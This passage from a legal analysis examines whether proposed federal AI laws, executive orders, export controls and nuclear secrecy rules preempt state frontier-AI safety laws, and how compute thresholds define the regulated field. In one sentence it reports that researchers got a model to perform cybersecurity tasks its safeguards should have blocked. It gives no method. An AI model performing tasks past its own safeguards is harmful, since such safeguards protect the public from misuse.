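Section 8 describes emergency orders as the "exclusive means" of limiting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The word "exclusive" was a major reason Illinois's warehouse rules were preempted in *Rice*, but there it described federal authority over the licensed owners. The FRONTIER Act instead restricts "any department, agency, officer, or employee of the United States, including the President", a list that does not include states. It then makes unauthorised actions of this kind by the same federal actors unenforceable.

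Recent events suggest why the sponsors wrote it this way. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock criticised the government for improvising with powers that were not designed for frontier AI and that gave the company no due process. Section 8 would make it harder for federal officials to do this again, but it would not by itself prevent California from creating its own shutdown power.

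The developer has a better argument under *Geier*. Congress would have chosen outside assessment for the biggest companies and emergency orders for imminent dangers, with a hearing and review in a single federal court. A state judge who blocked a model because its risk was unreasonable, but not imminent, could upset that balance. But the developer would need evidence that Congress wanted models with less urgent risks to reach the public, just as the Department of Transportation in *Geier* had explained why it wanted a variety of devices. *Williamson* suggests that federal law does not displace state law merely by leaving a company free to choose.

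The argument would be stronger if a licensed assessor had recently found the model's safeguards adequate. The state would then be considering much the same question and might reach a different answer, as Washington did on the design of certified oil tankers. But the assessor is a private organisation, and its report does not authorise a release.

The sponsors' description of section 9 suggests that the preempted field is narrow. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the section "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". A court that gave weight to this description would not infer a broader field covering every decision about a model's safety. The ban would probably survive, although a judge sympathetic to preemption could find a conflict in a particular case.

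### What counts as a new obligation

The same summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of state law that section 9 is meant to displace. But the bill forbids only state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers, and the word "new" makes it uncertain whether the bill would preempt those three acts.

It could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal act passes. On that reading, California's duties, which have applied since January 2026, would survive, and so would New York's if Congress acted after January 2027. Section 9 would mostly stop future state laws and preserve the ones that inspired it. But the bill says that no state may "adopt or enforce" such a law, and Congress would have less reason to write "enforce" if it cared only about laws that did not yet exist.

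"New" could also mean additional to the federal duties. States could then keep requirements that match federal ones. New York's usual 72-hour incident deadline might stay, and so might much of the Illinois audit, which closely resembles the yearly federal audit. States would lose the requirements that went further. For example, California could no longer require a company with $600 million in revenue to publish a framework if the company had spent too little on AI to count as large under the federal bill.

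Congress was clearer in the medical device clause, which preempts only state requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that patients could therefore still seek damages under state rules that matched federal requirements.

The second reading is probably better, because under it the word "enforce" adds more to the clause. But it would still leave developers with overlapping state and federal duties, and perhaps two sets of penalties. A judge who follows the Supreme Court's insistence on statutory text in *Garcia* would give little weight to the sponsors' summary. Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting "new", or by writing that the clause applies to laws passed before or after the act.

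The word "substantive" should cause less trouble. The three subjects consist almost entirely of duties to file, publish or submit to inspection. A state might argue that filing a report is merely procedural, but if these duties were not substantive, section 9 would have almost no effect.

A more practical problem is that states could lose the power to enforce their own requirements before developers have to meet the federal ones. Section 9 has no delayed starting date, but large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks and arrange their first audits. The largest companies might wait longer for an outside assessment, because that deadline runs from the date when the first assessor able to do the work is licensed. A supporter quoted by Capitol Releases wanted the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready.

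### How the House proposals changed

Section 9 is much narrower than the clause its sponsors first proposed. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which contained an early version of the auditing plan among dozens of provisions on schools, jobs and research. The draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. The ban would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

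The draft defined development to include deciding, before deployment, whether a model met the applicable safety thresholds. It would probably have preempted a state ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, because such a ban regulates that decision.

Bullock expected courts to ask what a state law did in practice, even if the law did not mention development. In the main precedent, *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, but federal law barred states from adding to federal rules on how slaughterhouses operate. The Supreme Court held that the sales ban was preempted because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses. Similarly, a state might regulate the "deployment" of a chatbot with rules the company could meet only by retraining it.

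On this view, the June draft would have displaced far more than frontier safety laws. Bullock thought it would almost certainly displace parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might displace state laws on children's use of chatbots. He judged the draft harmful overall because of this breadth, though he considered its federal safety provisions the best anyone had published. He would have accepted federal rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting that replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

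The July bill came close to that exchange. It named the three subjects and exempted laws protecting minors, so states would lose less authority than under the June draft. But it also dropped the three-year limit, so they would not automatically get that authority back. A summary from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn describes a broader Senate clause that would displace state rules for frontier developers on "the management of catastrophic risk". The hypothetical release ban would be unlikely to survive under that wording.

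In July 2026, Trahan praised the FRONTIER Act for giving developers "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But in November she proposed a revision that would make the federal requirements minimums, so states could add stricter ones.

Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) took the same approach in the SAFE AI Act. Their outline, released on 19 November, calls for mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).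 The sponsors released draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

Courts would give little weight to a sponsor's promise of a floor unless the statute contained a matching savings clause. Even a savings clause may not be enough. In *Geier*, the one in the car safety statute did not save the airbag claim. Justice Stephen Breyer accepted that Congress could choose to tolerate a conflict between state law and a federal programme, but saw no sign that it had done so in that statute.

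Americans for Responsible Innovation has suggested that Congress use more careful wording, stating that outside a narrow federal function, the law does not occupy the field of AI regulation or displace state law "by implication". Such a clause would directly answer the field argument and make a *Geier* argument much harder. It would probably not save a state law that made it impossible to obey a federal order.

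### The dispute over uniformity

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan credited California, New York and Illinois with serious work but argued for national rules, pointing out that AI risks cross state lines. A Lawfare article from the debate over SB 1047 likewise urged Congress to displace state laws on model development because of their national effects.

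Bullock also argues that the federal government has more capacity than the states to regulate AI companies well. Illinois lets AI companies choose and pay their own auditors under broad statutory standards, and he expects auditors to compete by being easy to work with. The federal government could write detailed rules on conflicts of interest and take away an auditor's licence. He also cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with California's law by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only in general terms. Federal regulators could set a minimum standard of quality for these frameworks.

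That is a good reason to create a federal programme, but a weaker reason to abolish the state ones. A company could hire a federally licensed assessor and still meet Illinois's audit requirement, perhaps by reusing much of the same work. The benefit of displacing the Illinois rule would be lower costs and less duplication, which matter less to companies that spend billions on AI than to a start-up.

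Opponents of preemption doubt that Congress will keep federal rules up to date. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) objected that the June draft would leave oversight largely to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. Bullock shares part of this concern because states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. A federal compromise from 2026 could remain in place long after models had become more dangerous and leave states unable to respond.

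An agency could also neglect rules that Congress had passed. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the programme, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Trahan's office says the June draft addresses this risk by letting state attorneys general receive the companies' non-public reports and enforce the federal duties themselves, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

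The July bill kept this arrangement, which would help if federal officials refused to sue. But state attorneys general could not strengthen a weak federal standard, and they could not issue an emergency order if the Commerce Secretary declined to.

Section 9 also does not fit the case for uniformity well. A developer can send similar incident reports to several states at modest cost, so another reporting deadline would shape national development far less than a state standard that determines which models may be released. Yet the FRONTIER Act would displace the reporting deadline and probably leave the release standard in place.

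## Whether existing federal law already occupies part of the field

The FRONTIER Act and its rivals are only bills, so a developer who wanted to avoid SB 53 today would have to rely on federal law already in force. The most likely candidates are two of President Trump's executive orders on AI, the export control statute that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026, and the secrecy rules in the Atomic Energy Act. The case for an occupied field is strongest for the secrecy rules, but that field covers only a small part of what the state acts regulate.

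### The December order and its task force

Trump set out his objections to state AI laws in an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He told the Attorney General to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Its lawyers can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

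No existing federal regulation specifies how frontier developers must manage catastrophic risk, which is an obvious weakness in the preemption argument. Trump came close to conceding this when he justified the task force as a measure for the period "until such a national standard exists". His policy cannot itself preempt state law, because *Garcia* requires preemption to come from the Constitution or a valid statute. *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, likewise concludes that the president created the task force with executive power alone and that its existence does not displace any state law.

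The interstate commerce argument is separate from preemption: even if Congress has done nothing, a state law can be struck down for discriminating against trade with other states or burdening it too heavily. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states. SB 53 also treats local and outside companies alike, so a developer challenging it would struggle to show why *Ross* should not apply.

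Trump also assigned tasks to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Andy Jung wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation on 22 June 2026 that only the Justice Department had met its deadline.

| Step in the December order | Progress by 22 June 2026 | Could it displace a state law? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by the task force | One case, in Colorado | Only if a court agrees |
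| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | Overdue | No |
| Limits on broadband grants to states with listed laws | Overdue | No, but a state might drop a law to keep the money |
| FTC statement on state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs | Overdue | No, it would only explain the agency's view |
| FCC proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard | Waiting for the Commerce list | Possibly, if Congress gave the FCC that power |

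The FCC proceeding could weaken the three state acts the most, because they consist largely of duties to publish and report, which a valid federal standard might displace. It probably would not displace the Illinois audit or the whistleblower provisions. But Congress put the FCC in charge of communication by wire and radio, and training an AI model is not obviously either. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the agency could not bar states from regulating broadband where the agency itself lacked authority to do so. The same objection would apply to an FCC standard for AI.

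### What the task force has done in court

The task force's only known case concerns a discrimination law, Colorado's AI Act, which would have required developers and users of AI systems to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that it was the only state law Trump singled out in the order. xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. The law firm Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the department's intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

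The department argued that Colorado was violating the Equal Protection Clause by compelling and authorising discrimination by race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. It did not rely on preemption. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked enforcement. Jung counts this as the task force's first win, but because Colorado had agreed to the pause, the court did not have to decide whether the equal protection argument was right. By June, Colorado legislators had advanced a narrower replacement.

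That argument would not help against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, which do not regulate discrimination. A First Amendment challenge is more likely, because Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. If that challenge succeeded, states might no longer be able to require developers to publish a safety framework, but the decision would rest on free speech and would limit Congress as well as the states.

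As of early December, there was no sign that the Justice Department had sued over any of the three frontier acts. In mid-June, AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no indication that the White House had gone to court against any state AI law. The article omits Colorado, but its finding is consistent with the record on frontier laws.

Jung notes that the department had a private plaintiff in Colorado and would find it harder to bring a case alone. It might not easily find another plaintiff among the leading developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026).

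States have become more assertive. Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September 2026 to regulate AI developers while preserving the states' ability to oversee them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). On 15 November California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. If OpenAI pleads preemption, a court may have to consider some of these arguments before Congress legislates. The claim about misleading the public would be hard to displace under *Oneok*, since states can bring such claims against any business.

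If a court accepted that a president's policy could displace state laws the president considers burdensome, all three acts would be at risk, along with state laws on hiring software, chatbots and much else. Judges would have good reason to refuse, because accepting the argument would let the president obtain by order something close to the moratorium that the Senate had rejected 99 to 1 five months earlier.

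### Voluntary review before release

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), comes closer to federal review of individual models. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

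A developer might argue that the president chose to cooperate with the industry and that compulsory state duties obstruct that policy. In *Geier*, the Transportation Department's preference for flexibility defeated a state claim over a missing airbag. But the department had adopted that policy in a formal regulation, under a statute that let it set car safety standards. Trump cited no comparable statute for the June order. He also wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from Congress.

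The order does not address state law, and the review it sets up covers only hacking. Even if developers had to take part in the review, they could at most argue that it displaces state duties on cyber risk. It would not overlap with California's and New York's requirements on biological weapons and loss of control.

Jung takes a much broader view of voluntary federal work, arguing that the bill by Senators Young and Cantwell would enable federal agencies to occupy the entire field of AI regulation. Under the bill, a federal centre would help those agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung's argument seems wrong, because the bill would give the agencies no new power to bind anyone. Developers could ignore a voluntary practice, so a state that made it compulsory would not contradict any federal decision.

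### How the government took two models off the market

On 12 June, ten days after Trump disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and including its own employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order looked a lot like licensing. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

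The dispute began when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same. The government had lifted the controls by 6 July, after Anthropic added safeguards.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company, confidentially and immediately, that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, although the ban covered foreigners of every nationality.

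It is doubtful whether this was legal. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and has written that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The department's best reply is that a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers to enormous numbers of questions. The rules on ordinary software count against that reply, because they do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

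In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the government's authority plausible, but far from clear for remote use of a model. He noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. A company challenged the order in federal court on 23 June. If the order exceeded the statute, it could not displace any state law.

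### From export controls to licensing in practice

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. According to Axios, the administration approved a broad launch in July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the administration's voluntary framework had become voluntary in name only, because the government could punish a company that refused. He thinks the president now decides, without explicit authority from Congress, what standards a model must meet and when the public gets it. In an October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner added that the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

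Conner describes the companies' position convincingly, but it does not follow that the states have lost any power. The government told OpenAI it could launch GPT-5.6 widely, but no statute required OpenAI to ask. In *Ray*, by contrast, Congress had made the tanker certificate compulsory, and a judge could compare Washington State's design rules with the federal ones. Here the framework is unpublished, so only a small circle of people can compare the Illinois audit with it.

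Lawful export controls would be a firmer basis for preemption, but they cover a different subject from state safety laws. The Commerce Department uses them to decide whether foreigners may have a technology. The 2018 act gives it no general power to decide whether a model is safe enough for Americans to use, and Anthropic could have kept serving American citizens if it had been able to identify them. SB 53 concerns how the company manages catastrophic risks.

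When Congress rewrote the export rules in 2018, it expressly preempted state laws on participation in foreign boycotts but included no similar clause for product safety. Under *Cipollone*, this suggests that Congress did not mean to exclude state safety rules, though a state law that conflicted with a particular export order could still be preempted.

Such conflicts are easy to imagine but small. A state could not make a company serve foreign customers whom the Commerce Department had told it to refuse. Illinois also could not require a developer to share controlled model weights, without a licence, with an auditor who was a foreign national. But the developer could hire an American auditor instead, and the rest of the Illinois act would still apply.

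### Does foreign policy add anything?

The developer could add that frontier AI is a matter of foreign policy, which the Constitution largely entrusts to the federal government. The Supreme Court gave weight to that concern in *Hines* in 1941 and went further in two later cases.

In 1996 Massachusetts restricted its agencies' purchases from companies that did business with Burma, whose military government was abusing human rights. Three months later Congress imposed milder sanctions and let the president tighten or lift them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the Massachusetts law. Companies could comply with both sets of rules, but the president could not offer Burma full relief from sanctions in return for reform while Massachusetts kept its own restrictions.

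*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is more useful to an AI developer because it involved a disclosure law. California required insurers to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families claim unpaid benefits. President Clinton meanwhile negotiated an agreement with Germany under which a foundation would handle such claims. The agreement did not expressly displace state law, but the Court ruled five to four against California because the disclosure law undermined the president's preference for voluntary settlement.

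A developer could present Trump's June order in the same way, as a presidential choice of voluntary cooperation over compulsory disclosure. The December order also describes AI as a race against foreign adversaries. But Trump was setting domestic policy in both orders, whereas Clinton had made a formal agreement with another government. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court refused to let a president's memorandum override Texas's criminal procedure, even though the president was trying to comply with an international court's judgment. It described *Garamendi* as one of a narrow line of cases about agreements settling claims against foreign governments and companies.

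Some lower courts have been more receptive. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), the Ninth Circuit struck down a California law that gave victims of the Armenian genocide and their heirs more time to sue insurers. It found that the law intruded on foreign affairs even without a conflicting federal policy. But the judges thought California's real aim was to take a position on a foreign controversy rather than to regulate insurance. SB 53 does not single out any country, and protecting Californians from cyberattacks and weapons is an ordinary public safety aim.

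Foreign policy therefore adds little to the developer's case now. It could add more if the president signed an agreement with another country to exchange model test results confidentially. Under *Garamendi*, that agreement might preempt a state's requirement that developers publish those results. The state's whistleblower protections and most of its reporting duties would be unrelated to the agreement.

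### Nuclear secrets inside a model

Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act, passed long before chatbots existed, may already give the federal government part of the field. The Act controls "Restricted Data", which is information the government has not declassified about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Since such information can be secret from the moment it is created, a model that combined public facts into a workable bomb design might produce Restricted Data.

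Zhang and Henderson distinguish between two ways of releasing a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter the answers, so perhaps only a dangerous answer would be secret. If the company publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the weights themselves might be secret from the moment training stored the information in them. Publishing them could then be a crime if the developer intended to harm the United States or had reason to believe someone would use the information to do so. They think a developer's own public warnings about nuclear risk could help prove that it had such reason. A framework published under SB 53 might contain such a warning.

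Their example of a state law at risk is California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for mass casualties from weapons that their models helped create, including nuclear ones. They argue that the federal government may have exclusive authority over this risk because the federal act already controls the dangerous information. They also rely on the mistaken claim that the Act has no savings clause, but even without one, the question would remain open.

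There is a strong case that the federal secrecy rules occupy the field of nuclear weapons information, and a court would be very unlikely to let California decide which facts about hydrogen bombs people may publish. But a state that requires a company to plan for catastrophic risks is not classifying or releasing information. The secrecy rules do not require AI developers to test their models, write safety frameworks or report incidents, so the state duties do not duplicate federal ones. California has also for decades made it a crime to possess weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear ones, which suggests that a state may protect its residents from a nuclear attack without interfering with federal control of nuclear secrets.

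The main precedent for applying the secrecy rules to a chatbot, the *Progressive* case, is also weak. The judge issued only a preliminary order, and the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. No appeals court decided whether the rules could constitutionally cover someone who worked only from public sources. Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that the ruling does not bind other courts.

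If a court accepted this argument in full, states would lose the power to regulate AI risks involving nuclear weapons. The three acts could still cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Much of what they require for radiological weapons would probably survive too, because instructions for spreading radioactive material stolen from a hospital with ordinary explosives need not reveal how a nuclear weapon works. SB 1047's liability rule would have been more vulnerable to preemption than SB 53, since a jury might have had to decide whether a model's answer revealed secret weapon designs.

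Testing raises a more immediate problem. To judge whether a model has given a correct bomb design, a tester may need to know the secret answer, and a private laboratory without security clearances cannot lawfully receive it. Under federal law, Illinois's auditors would also need clearances to read any Restricted Data in a developer's files. SB 53 causes less difficulty because it lets companies choose their own tests. A developer could leave the nuclear tests to cleared federal staff and describe that arrangement in its published framework without revealing the results.

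## Where the field ends when a licence depends on compute or capability

The nuclear secrecy rules have a fairly definite subject, since an expert can usually say whether a document explains how to build a hydrogen bomb. An AI licensing statute would need a boundary too, and several proposals in Congress set one at 10^26 training operations. Developers could use that threshold to determine whether they need federal permission, but a judge would still have to decide how much state law Congress meant to displace, because Congress can occupy a field wider than the models it licenses.

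### Three possible boundaries

A court could define the field as the safety of models above the licensing threshold, as catastrophic risk from AI models of any size, or as AI safety in general. The last definition would include harms such as discrimination and chatbots that encourage self-harm.

| State law | Safety of models above the threshold | Catastrophic risk from any AI | AI safety in general |
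|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Hypothetical duty to test a biology model trained with 10^24 operations for weapons risk | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Rules on children's use of chatbots | Probably outside | Outside | Inside |
| Ban on discrimination by hiring software | Outside | Outside | Probably inside |
| General fraud and negligence law | Probably outside | Probably outside | Probably outside |

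The three frontier acts fall inside the field under every definition, because they apply only to models above the same threshold and mainly address catastrophic risk. The choice of definition matters for other state laws, including any that a state might pass once smaller models become dangerous.

A judge who followed *Garcia* would look for the field's boundary in the statute's text. If every federal duty applied only above 10^26 operations, the narrowest definition would have the most support and "AI safety in general" would have almost none. The middle definition would be harder to dismiss, because Congress would be licensing large models because of catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that this risk is the statute's subject and that the threshold only marks where federal duties begin.

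Even the narrowest definition of the field needs to specify a purpose as well as a numerical threshold. In *Napier* the Court defined the field by the physical equipment, regardless of the states' purpose. If a judge treated models the same way, a state rule on children's chatbots would be preempted for chatbots running on models above the threshold but not for similar chatbots running on smaller models, a result Congress is unlikely to want.

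### When a model crosses the line

Suppose a developer uses 8×10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model to predict text. It then uses another 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing code and the training process reinforces whatever worked. The total is:

8×10^25 + 3×10^25 = 11×10^25 = 1.1×10^26

Neither stage reaches 10^26 alone. But the definition of a frontier model in the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, adds the compute from reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other substantial modifications to that of the original training run. The model's total is therefore 10 percent over the threshold, which it crosses two-thirds of the way through reinforcement learning.

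Under the bill, a company becomes a frontier developer once it begins training a model above the threshold, so a company that planned both stages would probably have federal duties from the start. One that added reinforcement learning later, to improve a disappointing model, would acquire those duties partway through training. If the preempted field were the safety of models above the threshold, a state could regulate the second company's model at the beginning of its training but not at the end.

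S. 2938 sets the same compute threshold but does not mention later stages. Reinforcement learning is training in any ordinary sense, so a court would probably count it toward the threshold. A developer could still argue that the finished model is a new system trained with only 3×10^25 operations.

The two bills also differ over specialised models. The FRONTIER Act applies only to models designed for general use, so a system trained purely on protein data would not be a frontier model even at 2×10^26 operations. S. 2938 covers any AI system above its compute threshold.

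Neither definition mentions the computing that another model uses to write training material. This is a considerable gap because developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes an early distilled model called DistilBERT. It kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the computing. If the same ratio held for the model in the example, which is far from certain, a close imitation would need roughly 3.3×10^24 operations.

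The FRONTIER Act deals with imitations only in its provisions on emergency orders. Unless the Commerce Secretary decides otherwise, an order against one model also covers any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, and the bill sets no minimum compute for the later model. The order binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them, so a rival that copied the model independently would be free to continue.

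### The same capability for less computing

Researchers keep finding better algorithms and better training data, so reaching a given capability takes less computing every year. If reaching that capability takes C operations today and that number falls by a factor of r each year, it will take C/r^t operations after t years.

Epoch AI's piece gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table applies those three rates to the model in the example and to a model trained with ten times the threshold.

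| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Operations needed to match the 1.1×10^26 model after one year | Time until 10^26 operations can match a 10^27 model |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5.5×10^25 | About 3 years 4 months |
| 10× | 1.1×10^25 | 1 year |
| 50× | 2.2×10^24 | About 7 months |

After about seven weeks at the slowest of these rates, a competitor could match the model in the example while staying below the compute threshold. At the middle rate, it would take about two weeks. Progress comes in jumps, so these times are only illustrative, but a fixed threshold would clearly stop covering a given capability within a few years.

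These estimates are uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of two to six times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, suggests a far higher rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly and found a median of about ten times a year, but individual results ranged from 2 to 400 times. It describes the method as quite unreliable.

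Progress below a fixed line might also be slower. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two innovations that help more as developers use more computing. If so, companies that stayed under 10^26 operations would miss some of the benefit.

However, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Some of the speedup may come from using more computing power, so it doesn't directly measure efficiency.

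Some of the leading models may already be below the compute threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. These included models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish's figure may cover a single training run, whereas the statutes add up the compute from every stage, so some of these models could still meet the threshold. Any that do not meet it are outside SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and would also be outside the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938.

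A fixed compute threshold can also become too strict. The International AI Safety Report says the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continues, ordinary commercial models could exceed 10^26 operations without being unusually dangerous for their time.

### Who can move the line

The FRONTIER Act addresses only the risk that the threshold becomes too strict. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review the threshold at least every two years and could raise it by regulation, with at least 180 days' notice, but the bill gives no power to lower it.

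This fits badly with the test that the Under Secretary must apply. The threshold should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. If a review found that models trained with 3×10^25 operations had become dangerous, the Under Secretary could publish that finding but would need Congress to act on it. (The power to raise the line also refers to a subsection of the definitions that does not exist, though a court would surely treat this as a slip.)

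Senate bill S. 2938 lets the Energy Secretary propose any new definition, including one with a lower compute threshold or one based on capability. The definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution and the president signed the resolution or Congress overrode a veto. That is roughly as hard as passing a new statute. The bill does require the Secretary's plan for permanent oversight to propose ways to keep up with improvements in efficiency.

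Even a power to lower the licensing threshold would not work forever, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, regulators could not realistically find everyone above the threshold.

Changing the compute threshold could also shift the boundary between federal and state power. If the Under Secretary raised it from 10^26 to 10^27, the federal duties would no longer apply to models between the two thresholds. Whether states could then regulate those models under the FRONTIER Act would depend on how a court reads section 9.

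### Which models section 9 reaches

Section 9 would bar new state duties on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Its provisions on transparency and auditing cover only matters related to "catastrophic risk", which must come from a frontier developer's work with a frontier model, and a frontier model must exceed the compute line. Those two provisions therefore seem not to displace state duties for small models, although the section refers throughout to an "AI model", a term with no size limit, which would otherwise suggest that they do.

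Read literally, then, the bill does not treat any risk from a small model as catastrophic, however dangerous the model is. If a state required the developer of a model trained with 5×10^25 operations to publish a safety framework, it would not be regulating catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, so section 9 would not displace the requirement.

A developer would ask why Congress wrote "AI model" if it meant "frontier model", a term it had already defined and used elsewhere. The best answer is that the wider term also covers small models when information about them relates to the risk from a frontier model. For example, a company might run its weapons tests on a small prototype of a frontier model, or use a small model to monitor a large one. Section 9 would then stop states from demanding that information about the small model. Congress also put the words "Frontier AI" in the heading of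 all three subjects, which supports the narrow reading.

That reading fits incident reporting less well. Section 9 covers reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", such as the theft of a model's weights, even if they have no link to catastrophic risk. It also covers events that bear on a model's potential to cause "catastrophic harm", which the bill does not define. Apart from the heading, nothing limits this part to frontier models.

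A state could therefore require the developer of the 5×10^25 model to publish a framework and pay for an outside audit, but probably could not require it to tell the state if someone stole the weights. This arrangement is probably unintended. Congress could avoid it by writing "frontier model" throughout section 9 or, if it wanted to displace state rules for every model, by defining catastrophic risk without reference to compute.

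If the narrow reading is right, raising the compute threshold would return power to the states. A model trained with 5×10^26 operations would stop being a frontier model if the threshold rose to 10^27, so its dangers would no longer count as catastrophic risks under the bill. An official who wanted to spare smaller companies from federal paperwork could expose them to state frameworks and audits instead.

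### Lines based on capability

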